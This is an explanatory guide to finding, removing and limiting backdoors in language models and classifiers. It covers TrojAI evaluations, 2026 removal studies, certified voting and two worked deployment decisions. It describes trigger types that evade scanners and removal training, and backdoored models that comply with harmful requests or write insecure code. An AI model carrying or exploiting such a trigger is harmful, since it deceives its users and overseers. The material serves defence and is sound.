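A detector can fail after even a modest change in the backdoors. In the TrojAI programme, four detectors had rated every backdoored language model as more suspicious than every clean one. Reese and colleagues report that the evaluators then tried them on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably, at most 95% of the time, and the worst of the four did about as well as guessing. The same change made little difference to most detectors for an older type of model that answers questions about a text.

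A second scanner helps most if it relies on a different assumption about the attacker. If two scanners each miss 12% of backdoors and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only about 1.5% of them. But if both look for fixed phrases, both will miss a trigger such as a polite tone. TrojAI's evaluators found that combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those from a single team.

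Many scanners also return a candidate trigger, which the user can test on new prompts.

### Weaknesses that nobody planted

A candidate trigger that changes a model's answers may still be a natural trojan, which the model learns by accident from its training data. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that treats grass as a sign of a cow because photographs usually show cows on grass.

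TrojAI's evaluators looked for natural trojans among the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had wrongly flagged. These made up 4 to 14% of the clean models in nine of the first 12 rounds, and at most 3% in the other three. The flagged models had often undergone stronger training on perturbed inputs. In one round of text classifiers, half of them had been trained on the same set of Amazon grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets used in that round. These patterns did not hold in every round, and many models with the same settings caused no false alarms.

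A false alarm does not prove that a model has a weakness, so the evaluators also searched for weaknesses directly. They computed patches that would make traffic-sign classifiers misread a sign. The smallest patches covered 5 to 15% of the sign, about as much as the planted triggers did. Patches worked on clean models too, though less reliably than planted triggers, which almost always succeed. Computed patches worked better than black patches or random noise, so the effect did not come only from covering part of the sign.

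In the backdoored models, the search sometimes found the planted trigger. Among patches that worked more than 80% of the time on signs that already had a planted trigger, 73% led to the same wrong label as that trigger. The same kind of search can therefore find both planted and natural weaknesses.

Language models can have natural trojans as well. For example, the word "tomatoes" reversed a film-review classifier's verdicts. There is much less evidence of natural trojans in large language models. Reese and colleagues expect them to arise from stereotypes and accidental correlations in the training text, but their experiments, on models with 7 and 9 billion weights, examined only planted triggers. They also found very few earlier studies.

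If a scanner finds a phrase that makes a company's spam filter accept any message, the filter has a real weakness, because anyone who learns the phrase can get spam through. This doesn't prove tampering, because an honest supplier could have delivered the same model. Poisoned examples in the training data or an unauthorised change to the weights would be much better evidence. The company should report the phrase as a fault and stop relying on the filter until someone has fixed it, but it shouldn't accuse the supplier of sabotage.

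### Changing the input

A user who does not know the trigger can try to destroy it by altering every input before it reaches the model. Many image triggers consist of fine detail, which a program can blur or remove. For text, another language model can rephrase the prompt, or a program can delete some words.

Suppose a program makes ten copies of a prompt and deletes each word with a probability of 20%. A trigger of two words loses at least one of them in 36% of the copies. The chance that this happens in at least one of the ten copies is

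$$1 - 0.64^{10} \approx 99\%$$

A program can delete different words from copies of a prompt and compare the model's answers. If the backdoor needs two words together, some of the answers should differ from the others, and the program can send the prompt to a person. This works even for a closed model, but each question requires ten or more answers instead of one. Deleting a word such as "not" can also change the answer when no trigger is present. A trigger such as a polite tone would probably survive the deletions, as would one that works in fragments.

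Moving the trigger is less effective at stopping a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested trigger words at different points in 50 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat. One backdoor worked on 66% of the requests with the trigger at the start and 18% with it at the end. For two other backdoors, the same move lowered the rate only from 70% to 56% and from 66% to 64%. Altered versions of the trigger words could also activate the backdoors.

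One of the TrojAI teams corrected the model's internal activity and left the input unchanged. A second network compares the activity for a new picture with that for 300 reference pictures and adjusts it if necessary. In tests on image classifiers, this reduced the attack success rate to 7%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was 96% for backdoored models and 98% for clean ones. A version that rejected suspicious pictures did worse, with an attack success rate of 20% and accuracies of 84% and 91%. The team needed 288 example classifiers, half of them with known backdoors, to train the second network, and few users have such a collection.

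### Asking a second model

If one developer's model has a planted trigger, an independently trained model will probably not react to it. A company can therefore run both models on the same inputs and have a person check any input on which they disagree. In Nakkiran's experiments with image classifiers, perturbations that exploited the quirks of one network hardly ever fooled a newly trained one. But ordinary perturbations fooled the new network about half the time, so comparing the two networks would have missed many of those.

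A company that checks one model's output against another's should choose a second one built on a different base model and, as far as it can tell, different training data. Two fine-tunes of the same public model can inherit the same backdoor, and two developers may have collected the same poisoned web pages.

The company also has to pay for two models and for the checking. Suppose each of two classifiers makes a yes-or-no decision correctly 95% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in

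$$2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 = 9.5\%$$

of cases, so a person has to check 95 of every 1,000 decisions even if neither model has a backdoor. Chatbots rarely give identical answers, so a person or a third model has to judge whether a difference matters.

A user who cannot find a suitable second model can train imitations of the suspicious one. In Reese and colleagues' method, several "student" models learn to copy the original, and a statistical test measures how far they differ from it. Backdoored originals differed from their students in ways the test could detect. The programme counted this among its most successful methods for users with little data, but its final report gives no success rate.

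### Planting a backdoor to remove another

Several groups reported in 2026 that training can remove an unknown backdoor if the user first plants a known one. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models that refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret trigger.

The researchers first fine-tuned the suspicious model to comply with harmful requests containing the word "BadMagic", using 200 examples. They then trained it to refuse such requests, using another 200. This second step also weakened the unknown backdoor, apparently because both backdoors switch off refusals in a similar way. The researchers compared how different triggers changed the model's activations, using a similarity score in which 1 means the changes are in the same direction. In the middle and later layers, backdoors with the same type of trigger scored 0.8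 to 1.0, and many pairs with different types of trigger scored 0.6 to 0.8.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights. The unknown trigger was either a random string of letters, Shakespearean style, or a particular sentence structure. The quality score, out of ten, is for the model with the random-string trigger. BEEAR is an earlier removal method.

| Treatment | Attack success: random string | Attack success: Shakespearean style | Attack success: sentence structure | Quality score |
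|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% | 5.30 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals only | 58% | 88% | 24% | 5.40 |
| Storing the weights less precisely | 83% | 88% | 69% | 5.12 |
| BEEAR | 8% | 59% | 16% | 1.59 |
| Planting and removing a backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% | 5.44 |

BEEAR nearly removed the random-string backdoor but left a model that was hardly usable. TrojAI's fidelity score takes both effects into account:

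$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{quality}_{\text{after}}}{\text{quality}_{\text{before}}}$$

Here ASR is the attack success rate. With the quality scores from the table, BEEAR scores about 0.27 on the random-string backdoor and the planted-backdoor method scores about 1.01. A user needs the trigger to calculate this score, so the score can help them choose a method but not check whether the method worked on a suspicious model.

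Across three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the method reduced attack success from 55–93% to 0–7%. It also lowered Mistral-7B-Instruct's quality scores from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2. The researchers measured attack success on only 99 prompts and counted every answer without a typical refusal phrase as a success. They did not test the method against attackers who prepare for it.

The main limitation is that the user has to know what the attacker wants the model to do. Planting and then removing a backdoor that made the model insult people did not reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests. A user who fears several kinds of misbehaviour would have to plant and remove a backdoor for each, which could damage the model.

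### When removing one backdoor removes others

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied this limitation more systematically in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. They used six models with 1 to 8 billion weights, each with up to eight backdoors that had different effects. They trained each model to ignore one trigger and measured what happened to the others.

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing a backdoor that switched the text to German, to capitals or to lower case also removed the one that switched it to French. Training on ordinary text alone removed none of the backdoors. A backdoor was more likely to disappear the more closely the changes inside the model resembled those needed to remove it.

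Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of the others. Iwahana and colleagues removed a backdoor that added "You are stupid" to every answer, but the backdoor they planted served the same purpose. These results would be consistent if removing an unknown backdoor requires planting one that makes the model do something similar. Nobody has shown how similar it must be.

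The removal training used about 84 million tokens, in 20 steps of 1,024 texts with 4,096 tokens each. Many companies could afford this for a small model. All the triggers consisted of three unusual words, so the models may have learned partly to ignore unusual words in general. The same training might have less effect on triggers such as a date or a tone.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*, also plant known backdoors and then train the model to give normal answers. They report that attacks succeeded 4.41% of the time on average afterwards, and that performance on ordinary tasks stayed within 0.5% of the original.

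Li and colleagues wrote a program that searches for tokens that act like a trigger, identifies the neurons most involved in the model's response to them, and switches those neurons off. Switching off 0.1% of the neurons in six open models reduced attack success by more than 95% in relative terms and kept about 97% of normal performance on average. If a backdoor worked 66% of the time, a 95% reduction would leave it working about 3% of the time. The search relies on harmful requests, so it may miss a backdoor that only slants political answers.

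### Why complete removal is unsolved

Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model's normal performance. Existing methods can reduce the threat, but the user cannot be certain the model is clean afterwards.

Even a low remaining success rate can be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. If a trigger still works on 7% of prompts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is

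$$1 - 0.93^{50} \approx 97\%$$

At 1%, it is still about 39%. A limit on repeated requests would help, unless the attacker needs only one success and is patient.

A user who does not know the trigger also cannot measure how often it still works after an attempt to remove it. In the replication of *Sleeper Agents*, a backdoor that seemed to be gone came back after further training. Trying to remove hidden triggers is therefore a reasonable precaution for a model that has passed its other tests, but a company that has found a harmful trigger in a model should not accept that model just because it has tried to remove the trigger.

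### What a certificate can guarantee

Certified methods aim for a mathematical guarantee instead of good results against known attacks. Reese and colleagues mention randomised smoothing, which adds noise during training so that small changes to the data affect the result less. They give no measured results for it and say the field needs more methods with reliable guarantees.

A simple voting scheme shows what such a guarantee might look like and why it is expensive. Suppose a developer divides the training examples at random among 1,000 classifiers, so that each example goes to exactly one of them, and lets the classifiers vote on every answer. A single poisoned example can then change at most one vote. If an attacker contributes $r$ poisoned examples, the winning answer is safe as long as

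$$n_1 - n_2 > 2r$$

where $n_1$ is the number of votes for the winner and $n_2$ the number for the runner-up. The factor of 2 is there because a changed vote can take one from the winner and give it to the runner-up. If 760 classifiers vote "reject" and 240 vote "approve", the margin is 520, and no set of 250 poisoned examples could have changed the outcome.

This holds for every possible trigger, including a polite tone. But the developer must train 1,000 models, each on a thousandth of the data, and these will usually be much less accurate than one model trained on all of it. The scheme needs at least 501 models to guarantee an answer against 250 poisoned examples, the number that was enough to plant a trigger in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

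The guarantee also covers only poisoned training data, not changes an intruder makes to the finished weights. A user who receives a single finished model cannot apply the scheme to it. If a supplier offers a certificate, the user should ask which kind of tampering it covers, how many poisoned examples it allows for, and what share of ordinary inputs it holds for.

### Where the model came from

Some backdoors are provably undetectable by any scanner, so users also need evidence about who could have tampered with a model. This evidence, called provenance, includes signatures on the model's files and records of its data and training.

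To sign a checkpoint, the developer computes a digital fingerprint of the file and uses a secret key to produce a signature for it. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes even one weight afterwards, the check fails. Signing protects users against altered copies in public repositories and against intruders who can reach the stored weights but not the key. It does not show that the weights were free of hidden triggers when the developer signed them.

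If a user discovers a suspicious phrase, a developer with records of the training data can search the data for it and find out who supplied the examples. Reese and colleagues warn of attackers who publish a dataset under a name that is easily confused with a well-known one. Recording the exact source and fingerprint of each dataset would help reveal the mix-up. The researchers also warn about insiders, so the developer should record who changed the data, the training code or the weights, and keep those records where the same people can't alter them.

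Provenance can also change the starting assumption in the scan calculation. If the company assumed, because of good records, that 0.1% of comparable models have a backdoor instead of 1%, a clean scan would lower the probability of a backdoor to about 0.012%. But no published study measures how much a signature or a data record lowers the risk, so a company has to use its own judgement.

### Limiting the damage

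A company can also restrict what the model may do, which helps even if its assumptions about triggers are wrong. The expected loss is at most

$$P(\text{backdoor}) \times \text{largest possible loss}$$

Suppose a model could cause a loss of \$10 million. With a 1% chance of a backdoor, the expected loss is up to \$100,000. A clean scan lowers this to about \$12,000, or to \$56,000 if half of all backdoors are of a kind the scanner cannot detect. If the company instead restricts the model so it can cause a loss of at most \$100,000, the expected loss falls to \$1,000 even without a scan.

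Such restrictions might include a spending limit, no access to passwords, or a rule that a person must approve every payment. They have to be enforced outside the model, by ordinary software that the model cannot change. An instruction in the system prompt is not enough, because a backdoor might make the model ignore it. Restrictions also make the model less useful, since a model that needs approval for everything saves little work.

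### Worked decision: a downloaded fine-tune

A software company wants to use a fine-tuned model with 8 billion weights that somebody has published online. The model will suggest code for an online shop, and programmers will review its suggestions.

The company first asks the publisher which base model they used, what data they added, who could change the weights and whether they inserted a trigger as a fingerprint. It also asks for the training data. If the publisher provides it, the company can check it and do its own fine-tuning on a signed copy of the base model. The company then doesn't have to trust the publisher's weights, although the base model or the data could still be poisoned.

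Here the publisher names the base model but doesn't share the data. The company checks the signature and scans the file and the chat template for malware. It then runs Microsoft's scanner, including the test for insecure code, and the scanner returns ten suspicious phrases.

The programmers try each phrase on 200 new programming tasks, with and without the phrase, and give the same prompts to the base model. They use a separate program to count security flaws. For one phrase they get these results:

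| Model | Flawed code without the phrase | Flawed code with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6% | 6% |
| Downloaded fine-tune | 7% | 31% |

For the fine-tune, the number of flawed answers rises from 14 to 62, an increase about six times as large as the variation expected from chance. The company repeats the test on another 200 tasks to rule out a mistake and gets a similar result. It then rejects the model, which it can do without knowing whether somebody planted the phrase.

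If the share had risen only from 7% to 9%, chance could easily have explained the difference. Testing ten phrases also gives about a 40% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance by luck, if the tests are independent. The company should therefore rerun any test with a borderline result before it rejects or accepts the model.

If no phrase has a reproducible effect, the company compares the fine-tuned model with the base model on the company's own tasks, varying the year, the programming language and the customer's name. If it finds nothing again, it can use the model for suggestions, as long as people and a separate security program check the code and the model has no access to passwords or the live shop.

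The company should not deploy the model if its signature is invalid, even if it passes every other test, because the file is not the one that its supposed publisher signed. It should also not deploy the model if the publisher refuses to name the base model, because the company then has nothing to compare the fine-tune with. If the company wanted the model to change payment software without review, it should not use this fine-tune, because the model could pass the scan and still contain a trigger that the scanner cannot detect.

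### Worked decision: a closed model behind an interface

An online shop wants to use a closed model to answer complaints and decide on refunds. The shop can only send and receive text, so it cannot scan the model's weights or check a signature on them.

The shop asks the provider to keep it on one version of the model and to give advance notice of any change, including changes to filters. It asks who can alter the weights, how the provider filtered its training data, and whether the provider will report security incidents promptly. It also asks what access outside auditors had and whether any of them searched for hidden triggers, because a model can be audited without such a search.

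Next, the shop tests the model on 3,000 old complaints with known correct decisions. If the model never wrongly approves a refund, the shop can be 95% confident that wrong approvals occur in less than 0.1% of similar complaints. This test can easily miss rare triggers, so the shop also takes 300 complaints and makes ten versions of each, changing one detail per version, such as the date, the language, the tone or the customer's employer. None of these details should affect the decision. If changing one of them repeatedly does, that is a reason to stop, whatever the cause.

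The shop removes invisible characters where the language does not need them. It uses a model from another developer to make a second decision on each refund, and sends the case to an employee if the two decisions differ. It keeps records of the complaints and decisions so it can investigate later.

Finally, the shop writes ordinary software that limits automatic refunds to \$50 each and 200 a day. The model cannot change these limits or see other customers' data. A hidden trigger could then cost the shop at most \$10,000 a day in refunds, and an employee who checks the records every morning could stop the loss early.

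If the provider refuses to say who can alter the weights, the shop might still use the model with these limits, because it can afford the worst case. It should not use the model if it cannot enforce the limits, for example because the provider's product issues refunds directly. If the provider replaces the model without notice, the shop should switch off automatic refunds until it has repeated the tests on the new version.
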